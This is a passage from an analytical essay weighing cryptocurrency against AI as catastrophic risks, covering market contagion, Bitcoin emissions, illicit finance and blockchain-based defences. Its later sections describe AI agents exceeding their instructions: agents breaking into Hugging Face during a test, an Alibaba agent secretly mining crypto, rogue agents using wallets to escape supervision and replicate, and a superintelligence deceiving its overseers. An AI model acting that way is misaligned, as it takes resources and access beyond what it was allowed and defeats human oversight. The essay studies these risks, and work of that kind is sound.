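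Much of the use of AI is shallow, however. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to gain the next 100 million. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and low use can rise quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the software began to choose the model for the user, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically.

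Wide use of AI need not make companies richer either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck. In law and science, it can also start an arms race. If two law firms both use AI to write twice as many documents, each has more to read, neither gains an advantage, and their profits may stay flat. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, asks what AI has achieved beyond helping some engineers do some things faster. Transformer also quotes Matthew Zeitlin, who gives the obvious reply that doing things faster is a rise in productivity.

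All of this is strong evidence that AI is more useful than crypto, but only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. Nearly everyone uses electricity, for example, and nobody expects it to take over the world. The evidence on use shows that AI is not an empty product like the worst crypto tokens, but it doesn't show whether a powerful and useful technology will escape control.

### AI as normal technology

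Narayanan and Kapoor have a better sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on hype or crypto. By calling AI a "normal technology", they mean that people should treat it as a tool they can control, not as something like a separate species. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that several slow stages separate a new AI ability from its effect on the world. Developers first improve a model, then turn it into products. People have to learn to use those products, and finally companies, laws and professions have to adapt, which can take decades. Air traffic controllers in the United States still rely on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though its drawbacks are obvious. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think that both harm and benefit come from deploying AI rather than developing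 it, they expect people to have many chances to intervene.

Separately, they argue that people can keep AI under control even if its goals differ from human goals, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They therefore focus more on resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb and recover from unpredictable harms, than on forecasting how AI might take over.

The argument about slow adoption is convincing for jobs and economic growth, but less so for a loss of control. A hospital must approve an AI system before doctors use it, but a system that breaks into the hospital's computers does not need approval. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so some of the harm came before deployment. The attack also counts against the claim that control is easy, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents.

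AI companies can also use their own systems without waiting for anyone else to adopt them, so self-improvement could happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, since better software cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance through self-improvement. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far AI can speed up the making of better AI, a question unrelated to crypto.

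The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan has argued that AI may already match human intelligence in general, yet he dismisses the danger of extinction. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he calls it a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and compares it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. Castor and Gerard likewise trace the fear to *Frankenstein* and a 1920 Czech play about robots. But the origin of a fear does not show whether it is justified, and the comparison with aliens is weak because companies are spending billions of dollars to build powerful AI.

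A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its writer admits to sharing the wish. Dan Williams (2026) takes a more useful approach in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there, and rejects the idea that people who expect superintelligence are charlatans like the founder of Theranos. Someone could accept that AI systems will eventually outdo people at most intellectual work and still agree with Ding that predictions of "two years away" are nearly always wrong.

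### Findings that would support the sceptics

Several possible findings would make the sceptics' case much stronger:

- AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, but progress does not speed up, because experiments, chips or data still limit it.
- Ordinary security measures reliably stop AI agents from exceeding their instructions for several years, even as the agents become more capable.
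- Customers abandon AI when they have to pay its full cost, and say that it could not do the work.
- Internal documents show that company leaders privately dismissed the dangers they described in public, as tobacco companies privately accepted dangers that they denied.
- Researchers with nothing to gain from the industry examine the main arguments for catastrophe and lower their estimates, as physicists dismissed the fear of black holes.

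The first two would matter most, since they concern what AI can do and whether people can control it. Evidence of dishonest companies would discredit those companies' warnings but not Bostrom's or Hinton's. A disappointing new model would matter little. Many people became more sympathetic to *AI as Normal Technology* after the release of GPT-5, but Narayanan and Kapoor told these people that they had misunderstood the argument, which never assumed that progress would stop. Narayanan and Kapoor are now expanding their own tests of AI agents into an early-warning system that would show when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work.

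## How much harm cryptocurrency can do directly

Critics of AI usually cite crypto as an example of hype, but crypto also does harm directly. Its crashes have cost people their savings, and the electricity that runs Bitcoin adds to global warming. Rough upper limits on both harms are easy to calculate, and they show how close crypto alone could come to causing a global catastrophe.

### What a fall in prices destroys

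All tokens together were worth $1.93 trillion on 4 December 2026, according to 1news.az's *Crypto market value falls below $2 trillion for first time since 2024* (2026). The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so if every token became worthless, the loss on paper would be less than 2% of a year's output.

The loss to society would be smaller still, because market value is only the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. If a company creates 10 million tokens and sells 1,000 of them for $10 each, the market value is $100 million, although buyers have paid only $10,000. If the price then drops to $1, newspapers can report that $90 million has vanished, but the buyers are $9,000 poorer and the company still has their $10,000. Society loses the electricity, computers and programmers' time that went into the tokens, most of which were used up before the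 price fell.

However, a crash can cause new losses if it bankrupts companies or makes banks cut their lending. The size of the market is a poor guide to how large those losses will be. In 2007 American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) came to about $1.3 trillion, less than crypto was worth in December 2026, and losses on them helped to set off a world recession. The losses did so much damage because banks had bought the mortgages with borrowed money and the banks' own lenders panicked. The danger from a crypto crash also depends on who owns the tokens and how much they have borrowed.

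### From a crash to banks and government bonds

The trouble would probably begin with borrowing inside crypto. A trader might borrow $60 against tokens worth $100, under a contract that sells the tokens if their value falls to $80. A 20% drop then forces a sale, which pushes the price down further and triggers the next trader's forced sale. In October 2025 a surprise tariff announcement by President Trump led to forced sales on a historic scale, as PYMNTS's *Crypto Downturn Erases $1.2 Trillion From Market* reports.

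If a sale brings in less than the loan, the lender bears the difference. A crypto lender that has itself borrowed from customers may have to stop withdrawals. A bank that has lent to crypto companies loses part of its capital. It can also lose deposits, because exchanges and stablecoin issuers keep cash in banks and withdraw it when their own customers leave. To cover these withdrawals, the bank may have to sell bonds at a low price.

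Stablecoins are cryptocurrency's most direct link to government debt. An issuer with $100 billion of tokens in circulation might hold $80 billion of short-term US government debt and $20 billion in banks. If holders cash in $30 billion of tokens within a week, the issuer has to empty its bank accounts and sell $10 billion of the debt. Heavy selling lowers the price of that debt, which banks and investment funds use as security for very short loans. The lower price could make credit scarcer for people who have never owned a token.

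The amounts are manageable at present. In late 2025 all stablecoins together were worth about $290 billion, while the US government had more than $6 trillion of short-term debt outstanding. Even a run on every stablecoin would put less than 5% of that debt up for sale. When investors rushed to sell government bonds at the start of the Covid pandemic, the US central bank bought roughly $1 trillion of them within weeks, so it could probably absorb a run of this size. A run would be harder to absorb if stablecoins grew tenfold.

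### The failures of 2022 and 2023

TerraUSD, a stablecoin with about $18 billion in circulation, collapsed in May 2022. It relied on a sister token, Luna, rather than an adequate reserve of dollars. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of Luna, which the system created on demand. When holders lost confidence and made the exchange in large numbers, the new supply of Luna drove down its price, so the system had to create even more Luna for each TerraUSD. Within about a week the two tokens had lost roughly $40 billion in market value. The losses bankrupted the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, and two crypto lenders, Celsius and Voyager, failed soon afterwards. Tether, the largest stablecoin, paid out about $10 billion in withdrawals over the following weeks, and no large bank failed.

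The collapse of FTX that November did spread from crypto to a bank and then to bonds, though on a small scale. The exchange had secretly lent customers' money to its founder's trading firm and was about $8 billion short when they asked for it back. Two more crypto lenders, BlockFi and Genesis, went bankrupt. Frightened crypto companies withdrew more than $8 billion from Silvergate, a small Californian bank that specialised in serving them. Silvergate had to sell bonds at a loss of more than $700 million, and in March 2023 it announced that it would close. It repaid its depositors in full. FTX's administrators eventually recovered enough to pay most customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, though those customers missed the later rise in token prices.

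Two days after Silvergate's announcement, trouble spread in the other direction, from a bank to a stablecoin. Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, failed because of bond losses and a run by depositors. Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion reserve there. Losing all of it would still have left about 92 cents behind each token, but USDC fell to about 88 cents. Holders feared that others would get out first, and Circle could not redeem tokens normally over the weekend. The price recovered when the US government guaranteed every deposit at the bank. Although Circle's reserves were far better than TerraUSD's, it still needed a public rescue of its bank to end the panic quickly.

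### The much larger fall of 2025 and 2026

Crypto prices reached a record in October 2025. Data providers differ on the market's total value at that peak. Figures in Action Forex's *Crypto Market Lost $1 Trillion and May Lose Another* imply about $4.3 trillion, while those that PYMNTS takes from the *Financial Times* imply about $4.8 trillion. By 4 December 2026 the market had lost between $2.4 trillion and $2.9 trillion. Bitcoin fell by about 60%, from a record of roughly $126,000 (Milliyet, *Bitcoin 65 bin doların altına geriledi*, 2026) to $51,000.

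The European Central Bank (ECB) had assessed the danger in its November 2025 review, near the start of this fall, when the market stood at $3.3 trillion. According to *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek account of the review on reporter.gr, the bank considered the risks from stablecoins to the euro area limited for the time being, but was concerned about speculative borrowing and the close links between stablecoins and ordinary finance.

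A year later, with the market at about half its peak, the ECB still described euro-area banks as well positioned to absorb shocks. Crypto owners had by then lost about $2 trillion on paper, far more than in the failures of 2022, without causing a banking crisis. This is the best evidence that most crypto losses fall on the people who own it. A faster crash could turn out differently, because lenders had more than a year to reduce their exposure and wouldn't have that time if the market fell as far in one week.

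Crypto might collapse completely if the mathematics that protects it failed. Bitcoin's owners approve payments with digital signatures that ordinary computers cannot feasibly forge. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge them, and its owner could then spend other people's coins. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to methods designed to resist quantum computers. Shortly before, Anthropic had announced that Claude had found a theoretical weakness in one of those methods. Anthropic thought there was no practical threat because an attack would need more computing power than exists, and the agency saw no immediate and widespread threat, but investors sold anyway. If someone could break such methods, bank payments and military communications might also be at risk, and crypto would be a small part of the damage.

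### AI shares and the debt behind data centres

AI could cause a larger financial crash than crypto. In October 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia, whose products run most leading AI systems, became the first company worth $5 trillion, more than all the world's tokens were worth at their peak. A 40% fall in its shares would have cost its owners $2 trillion, about the value of the crypto market in December 2026. That would also be a loss on paper, but many more pension funds and other institutions own Nvidia shares than own tokens.

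In its *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025), the ECB called the stablecoin risk limited but expected real losses if AI companies' profits disappointed investors. It concluded that investment funds and other financial firms outside banking would probably suffer because they hold so many American assets, concentrated in a few companies. Some of these funds let investors withdraw at short notice but own assets that take longer to sell, so a wave of withdrawals could force them to sell quickly and lower the value of other investors' holdings.

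By November 2026 the ECB was also worried about debt. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports its warning that companies increasingly borrow to build AI infrastructure, so losses could spread from shares to bonds. If a data centre cost $100 million, of which $80 million was borrowed, and its value fell by 30%, the owners would lose their whole $20 million and the lenders would be exposed to a loss of $10 million. Lenders with debts of their own can then pass losses on to their creditors. Bentzien, in *EZB/Vujcic*, adds that closer ties between banks and other financial firms could amplify a shock. The ECB thought cheaper AI models might be enough to start the fall in share prices, by undermining the profits investors expect.

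The markets for AI shares and crypto are also connected. In November 2025, doubts about the price of AI shares added to the pressure on crypto, and in 2026 investors sold Bitcoin partly to buy AI shares. Crypto would probably fall in a severe crash in AI shares, but AI shares stayed high during crypto's long fall. Either crash would be endurable in Bostrom's sense, so AI's greater risk here has little to do with the fear of extinction.

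### The claim that Bitcoin could cause 2°C of warming

Bitcoin uses electricity because of mining, the competition to add the next block to its ledger. Mining computers try one number after another until one computer finds a number that gives the block a hash, or digital fingerprint, below a set target. The winner receives new coins and the fees from the block's payments.

The most alarming estimate of how much Bitcoin could warm the climate appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in October 2018. *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C* (Mora et al., 2018) estimated that Bitcoin caused 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in 2017, while handling about 0.03% of the world's 314 billion cashless payments. It then assumed that Bitcoin would spread as 40 earlier technologies had, including dishwashers and credit cards, and that emissions would rise in step with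 the number of payments. Climate models suggested that a further 231 billion tonnes of carbon (about 850 billion tonnes of CO2) might be enough to push warming past 2°C. Under the paper's assumptions, Bitcoin would emit that much within 11 to 22 years.

| Speed of adoption | Bitcoin payments assumed | Increase over 2017 | Years until emissions could cause 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 78 billion in 2019 | 750 times | 11 |
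| Median | 11 billion in 2020 | 108 times | 16 |
| Slow | 8 billion in 2023 | 76 times | 22 |

The increases in the table come from a rebuttal, *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions* (2019), in which Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues rebuilt the calculation. They found that it wrongly assumed more payments would mean more electricity, when a block takes the same amount of work whether it holds one payment or thousands. This was the calculation's main assumption. Bitcoin payments had also been growing by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.3 a year, far less than the increases in the table. Part of the exaggeration came from starting the histories of older technologies too late. Mora and colleagues began the history of household electricity in 1908, when 10% of American homes already had it, although Edison had begun selling it in 1882. Leaving out the slow early years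 made new technologies seem to spread faster than they do.

The starting figure was too high as well. Mora and colleagues assigned many blocks to old machines that no longer earned enough to pay for their electricity. When Masanet and colleagues removed these machines, the estimate of electricity use in 2017 fell from 114 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) to 28. With more recent data on power stations, the emissions estimate fell from 69 million tonnes to 15.7 million. Mora and colleagues also assumed that mining machines and power grids would stay as dirty as they were in 2017 for the next hundred years.

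The original figures lead to an impossible result. Dividing 69 million tonnes of CO2 by 104 million payments gives about 665 kg per payment. If Bitcoin handled all 314 billion cashless payments at that rate, it would emit about 209 billion tonnes a year, nearly six times what the whole world emits. Each payment would also use about 1,100 kilowatt-hours, or $55 of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so somebody would have to pay the miners about $17 trillion a year to cover it. *Rational mining limits Bitcoin emissions* (Houy, 2019) is a second rebuttal based on this kind of economic limit.

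Bitcoin's later emissions also count against the projection. Cambridge researchers estimate that it was emitting about 48 million tonnes a year at the end of 2025, still less than Mora and colleagues had estimated for 2017. At that rate it would take more than 17,000 years to emit the 850 billion tonnes. Some press forecasts during the 2017 boom were even wilder. The International Energy Agency's *Bitcoin energy use* cites reports that Bitcoin was on track to use all of the world's energy by 2020.

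### A limit set by miners' income

In 2021 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum used miners' income to work out the most that Bitcoin could emit. Miners compete until further mining no longer pays, so over time they cannot spend more on electricity than they earn. At a Bitcoin price of $40,000, they would earn about $13 billion a year. If they spent all of it on electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, they could buy:

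**$13 billion ÷ $0.05 per kWh = 260 billion kWh, or 260 TWh**

The post assumed emissions of 0.85 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the American average. That gives a total of 221 billion pounds, or about 100 million tonnes, which was 0.28% of the world's CO2 emissions of 36.4 billion tonnes. The true figure should be lower because miners also have to buy machines and pay staff, but it could be higher if they found electricity for much less than five cents per kilowatt-hour or used unusually dirty power.

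The University of Cambridge's measurements fall below this limit. In 2025 it reported that, as of June 2024, Bitcoin mining consumed 138 TWh, about 0.5% of the world's electricity, and emitted 39.8 million tonnes. Sustainability Online's *More than half the energy used to mine Bitcoin last year* puts those emissions at 0.08% of the global greenhouse gas total. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports that consumption had risen to about 190 TWh by December 2025 because miners ran more machines, while emissions rose less steeply, to 48 million tonnes, because more of the power came from dams and other low-carbon sources. The newer figures are preliminary and come from a survey covering little more than half of the network's computing power. Cambridge has corrected its estimates before, because its older index at times overestimated consumption (Neumueller,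 2023).

The limit on miners' electricity use rises and falls with the price of Bitcoin. Khaleej Times' *How much power does bitcoin really use?* (2026) reports that miners now receive about 450 new coins a day, which is about 164,000 a year. At the November 2025 price of $89,500, those coins were worth $14.7 billion, enough to buy 294 TWh at five cents per kilowatt-hour. At $51,000 they are worth $8.4 billion, enough to buy 168 TWh, which is less than the network was using a year earlier. If the price stays there, miners will have to switch off machines or find cheaper power.

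Some had already begun to do so. The investment firm CoinShares found that listed mining companies spent about $75,500 in cash per coin in the second quarter of 2026, and a coin was worth $58,400 at the end of that quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* reports that the network's computing power had fallen over six months for the first time since China banned mining in 2021.

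In a worst case where Bitcoin rose to $1 million and stayed there, miners could afford about 3,300 TWh a year, roughly an eighth of the world's electricity. Using the forum post's figure for emissions, that would produce almost 1.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 3.5% of the world total in 2021. These emissions would do serious harm and make climate targets harder to meet, but it would take more than six centuries for them to reach the 850 billion tonnes. Bitcoin's rules also halve the number of new coins about every four years, so the price would have to keep doubling to support the same spending, unless fees rose to make up the difference.

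Cryptocurrencies can run without most of this electricity. In 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people deposit coins and the software picks some of these depositors to add blocks. It now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026), or about one 24,000th of Bitcoin's annual rate of consumption in December 2025. Bitcoin's users could make a similar change, but they would have to agree on it, and miners with expensive machines have a strong reason to object.

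### Electricity for AI

AI now uses about as much electricity as Bitcoin, according to *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* (van Rooyen, 2026). The article uses Cambridge's older figure of 138 TWh for Bitcoin, so AI may still have been somewhat behind if the newer estimate of 190 TWh is right. All data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 TWh in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects about 945 TWh by 2030, with AI causing much of the growth. 21shares, which sells crypto investments, quotes these figures in *Myth* to defend Bitcoin, but the comparison is fair. The expected increase in data centres' consumption is almost three times what Bitcoin was consuming in December 2025.

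Van Rooyen argues that nothing caps AI's electricity use. Money does limit it, but much less tightly than it limits Bitcoin's. Bitcoin's software fixes the number of new coins, so extra mining only divides them among more machines. AI companies have more to sell when they use more electricity, and they can keep building data centres for as long as customers or investors will pay.

If Bitcoin collapsed, some of the power it uses would probably go to AI. CoinShares estimates that AI data centres make about $1.5 million in profit per megawatt each year, and Bitcoin mining about $0.5 million. Several large miners are already converting their sites. Converting is slow because AI computers need better cooling, faster networks and steadier power. Only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had moved any power to AI or similar computing, but more than 40% of the rest were definitely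 considering it.

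## Cryptocurrency as an aid to other catastrophes, and as a defence against them

Cryptocurrency's crashes and emissions would fall well short of a global catastrophe, but it might help someone else cause one, which would make it what Ord calls an existential risk factor. This was the main concern of the 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post that estimated an upper limit on Bitcoin's emissions. The post argued that critics should worry about payments that nobody can block, which could fund a biological attack, rather than about electricity. Others hope that blockchains will help people cooperate against the worst dangers.

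### Payments that nobody can block

According to the post, a terrorist group would need specialised knowledge, equipment and money to release an engineered pathogen. Dangerous knowledge is hard to contain, though governments might be able to control the machines that make DNA. Before Bitcoin, they could also put pressure on the banks and payment companies that handled every electronic transfer. A Bitcoin payment doesn't go through a bank, and there is no company that a court can order to stop it. The writer concluded that crypto makes it "basically impossible" to cut off terrorists' funds, and that this is permanent because the software is already public.

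A researcher who had worked on a RAND study of terrorist finance disagreed strongly in the comments. Investigators can trace payments on a blockchain far more easily than cash, because the ledger is a permanent public record. Once they link an address to a person, they can follow payments to and from that person, even years later. Most users buy and sell coins through exchanges that check their identity, and the exchanges and large miners would rather accept regulation than risk a ban. The researcher also thought terrorists' computer security was too poor to withstand an intelligence agency such as the NSA or Mossad.

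The writer replied that coins such as Monero and Zcash reveal much less about who paid whom. The writer conceded that the post was perhaps too provocative and that some illegal money also gets through as cash, but insisted that a single group with a "superflu" would be enough. The RAND author took the concession to mean that crypto would make little difference to terrorism either way.

Later events gave the RAND post some support. It had used Hamas as an example of a group that raised money in cryptocurrency. In April 2023 Hamas's armed wing asked supporters to stop sending Bitcoin because it feared for the donors' safety.

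One group would be enough to cause a catastrophe whether it used crypto or cash, so the comparison should count only the risk that crypto adds. Suppose that a capable group has an 80% chance of paying for its plan before the police notice, and that crypto raises this to 84%. The risk from such groups then rises by a twentieth, however hard the other steps are. Suppose also that a tenth of Ord's 1 in 30 risk estimate for engineered pandemics comes from groups that have to hide their money. Crypto would then add about 1/300 × 1/20, or 1 in 6,000. If these invented inputs were right, crypto would add more risk than all the natural dangers in Ord's table combined, but about 600 times less than AI.

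The inputs may be too high, because such groups have seldom lacked money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was very rich and tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but it failed for technical reasons. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost less than $500,000, and the plotters moved much of that through ordinary banks. If AI systems begin to supply the missing knowledge, money will be the remaining obstacle for more groups, and crypto's contribution will grow.

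### North Korea's thefts

North Korea is a harder test for the RAND author's view, because its government already has nuclear weapons and has long evaded United Nations sanctions. On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. Five days later the FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It warned that the thieves had already converted some of the stolen funds into Bitcoin and other coins and spread them across thousands of addresses.

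Figures for longer periods come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed in 2024 after Russia vetoed the mandate of the UN panel that previously did this work (AM 920 The Answer, *North Korea has stolen billions in cryptocurrency and tech firm salaries*). The team estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in crypto in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from Bybit (WorldECR, 2025). The US State Department later added $400 million, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). The 2025 thefts were worth about 7% of North Korea's annual economic output, which is roughly $30 billion by South Korean estimates.

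The monitors say this money helps pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. In a joint statement on the Japanese Foreign Ministry's website, the 11 countries attribute most of North Korea's hacking and fraud to organisations already under UN sanctions, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency. The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) adds that officials used stablecoins for procurement, which links cryptocurrency to weapons more directly than theft alone does.

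It is harder to say how much of the money goes to weapons. The monitors list weapons among the government's priorities, and stolen crypto that pays for fuel frees other money for missiles. The 11 countries that run the monitoring are the United States and 10 of its allies, which all have an interest in keeping up pressure on North Korea. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the monitors' work one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations, but notes that it draws partly on government submissions and private intelligence, which outsiders cannot easily check.

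Crypto has probably helped North Korea enlarge its nuclear arsenal and made sanctions less effective at restraining it, but the country had the bomb before Bitcoin existed. It first tested a nuclear device in 2006 and tested its largest so far in 2017, before most of the big crypto thefts. A larger arsenal and weaker sanctions could make a war that kills millions more likely, but they add much less to the risk of extinction. North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads, and RAND's team doubted that even the world's 12,000 could kill everyone.

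The Bybit case shows that the RAND commenter was right about tracing, but tracing may not be enough. The FBI identified the thief within days, and anyone could watch the coins move. Yet according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, North Korea has since turned all of them into ordinary money, and it relies on helpers in China, Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates to launder stolen crypto. Investigators cannot arrest people whom another government shelters. A small terrorist group would have less protection and far less skill, so North Korea's success is mainly evidence of what states can do.

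### AI agents with money of their own

Crypto might also help an AI system that acts outside its instructions. Such a system normally runs on computers that its developer can switch off. With money it could rent computers elsewhere or hire people to do what it can't. A bank asks for identity documents and an address before it opens an account, but a program can create a crypto wallet on its own by generating a secret number.

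In an online discussion of Buterin's ideas, one commenter wrote that a clever enough program could earn money, trade and hire people without dealing with a bank. Another objected that software can already trade through any service that accepts automated orders. The first commenter agreed that crypto might not matter much to existential risk, because an AI system that kept improving itself could take over ordinary banks just as easily. If so, crypto matters most for systems that can escape supervision but cannot yet deceive a bank.

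Tests in 2025 suggested that AI systems were near that range. In April the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the separate skills that a system would need to copy itself without permission. The best systems could rent computers from a cloud company but had trouble with identity checks. A system could avoid some of these checks by using a crypto wallet, but many cloud companies also check their customers' identities.

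A system could also steal the money. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents attacked simulated copies of smart contracts. They took $4.6 million in simulated funds from contracts that real thieves had robbed only after the models' training data ended, so the agents could not have learned the answers in advance. In another test, on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults, agents found two faults, worth $3,694. One of the two models cost $3,476 to run, so this kind of theft barely paid for itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seven months later were more capable, and a 2026 model might do better.

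In these tests, researchers told the agents what to do. At the end of 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported something closer to the feared behaviour. An agent in training had used some of the team's computers to mine cryptocurrency without being asked, and the team first learned of it from a security alarm. Text about mining is common in AI training data, so the agent may have been repeating a familiar pattern with no plan for the coins. The incident still shows that an AI system can begin to acquire money without being told to, and that its developers may not notice at once.

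Meanwhile, companies are making it easier for AI agents to make payments. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard from a team that includes people at the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The standard sets out how agents can find and review one another, pay for jobs and check the work. Buterin wants agents to be able to leave security deposits and settle disputes on Ethereum without a company in the middle. That same month, he objected to an agent meant to support and copy itself, but a blockchain processes that agent's payments in the same way as those of an agent booking a train ticket for its owner.

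Some controls remain. The main stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, so a rogue agent would be safer holding Bitcoin, though its price is volatile and fewer shops accept it. The agent's payments would also leave a public trail. But as with North Korea, the trail helps only if somebody can act on it, and an AI system that had already copied itself to other computers would be hard to stop.

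### A problem that two fields share

The case for crypto as a defence goes back at least to July 2016, when Buterin published a short essay urging blockchain researchers and existential-risk researchers to learn from each other. He argued that both groups try to control a complex, clever system with a simple one whose rules are hard to change later. A superintelligent AI told to cure cancer might conclude that the most reliable way is to kill everyone. Blockchain users are less dangerous, but they too will follow the letter of the rules and exploit any profitable loophole. Buterin compared AI safety to agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and blockchain design to agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

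He had a recent example in the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The previous month, a thief had exploited a fault in it and taken tokens then worth about $50 million. The DAO's rules imposed a long delay before anyone could withdraw money, which gave Ethereum's users time to consider rewriting the ledger. They rewrote it later in July and recovered the funds.

Buterin thought AI researchers could use several of the same precautions. Designers can build in delays and appoint guardians with enough power to stop an attack but not enough to carry one out. They can prove mathematically that a program will not take a certain action within, say, seven days. Separate teams can also build the same component, so that one team's mistake does not pass unnoticed through the whole system.

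The rescue of the DAO is weaker evidence for AI safety than it looks. It succeeded because people outside the contract agreed to override it and the thief could not stop them. A superintelligent system might persuade or deceive those people, or use the delay to prepare. The precautions are therefore more useful for present AI agents, which people can still interrupt, than for the superintelligence in Buterin's comparison.

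### Contracts as a tool for cooperation

A 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, arguing that blockchain should be a high priority for people who want to do the most good. It described the risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons as arms races, in which each side would prefer that everyone held back but fears that the others will not. Climate change has a similar structure. If blockchains made cooperation easier in general, they would reduce all these risks at once, along with others nobody has thought of yet.

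Smart contracts could help because they let people who distrust one another make binding promises. A contract might hold countries' payments for a vaccine factory and release the money only when 20 countries have paid. No country would risk paying alone, and none could take its money back after the others had joined.

However, a smart contract can use only the information on its ledger. Suppose that ten AI companies each deposit $1 billion and agree to forfeit it if they train a model above a certain size. The contract can hold the deposits, but somebody has to inspect the data centres and report a breach, and the companies have to trust that person. A company that expects to earn $100 billion from the larger model would also accept losing the deposit. The blockchain therefore provides neither inspection nor a strong enough penalty, which are the hard parts of any arms agreement.

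Promises built into a decentralised system are hard to break because the system is hard to change, but this also makes mistakes hard to correct. A commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that once many people depend on such a system, they find it hard to agree on a change, even if they later realise that its designers built in the wrong values.

The 2018 writer worked in blockchain, admitted having an incentive to believe the argument, called the hoped-for transformation "incredibly unlikely", and asked readers to attack the post's reasoning. The post is better evidence of what enthusiasts hoped than of what blockchains can do.

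### Buterin's programme of defence

In 2023 Buterin named his approach "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving a small group more power. The programme includes sturdier infrastructure, cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and tools that help people tell truth from falsehood, and much of it has nothing to do with crypto.

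Cryptography matters here mainly for privacy and computer security. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A voter could prove that she holds a valid passport from a particular country and has not voted before, without disclosing her name. A website could use such proofs to keep out thousands of fake accounts while keeping its users anonymous. Blockchains would add a shared record that no company or government controls.

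Buterin also has a reason to spread defensive tools widely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI developer's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth keeps accelerating, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. *EconoTimes' Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands (2026)* reports that in late November he again argued for wider defensive capacity and broader access to AI models with public weights. The same reasoning can also be used against his programme, since defenders with weaker AI might fall behind too.

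### A pause button for AI hardware

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his programme would take too long. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, building good defences will not be enough, and somebody has to slow the dangerous work. He answered in January 2025 in an essay that ChainCatcher republished as *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025).

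Buterin prefers legal liability. Users of AI would be liable for the harm they cause, and so might the companies that offer or build the systems. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. Liability does little to restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and which governments usually exempt from their own rules.

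If liability were not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer computers. As Windows Central describes the scheme, the hardware would keep running only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not quietly exempt a favoured country or army. The scheme could also require the bodies to publish each approval on a blockchain, but he treats this step, the only one that needs a blockchain, as optional.

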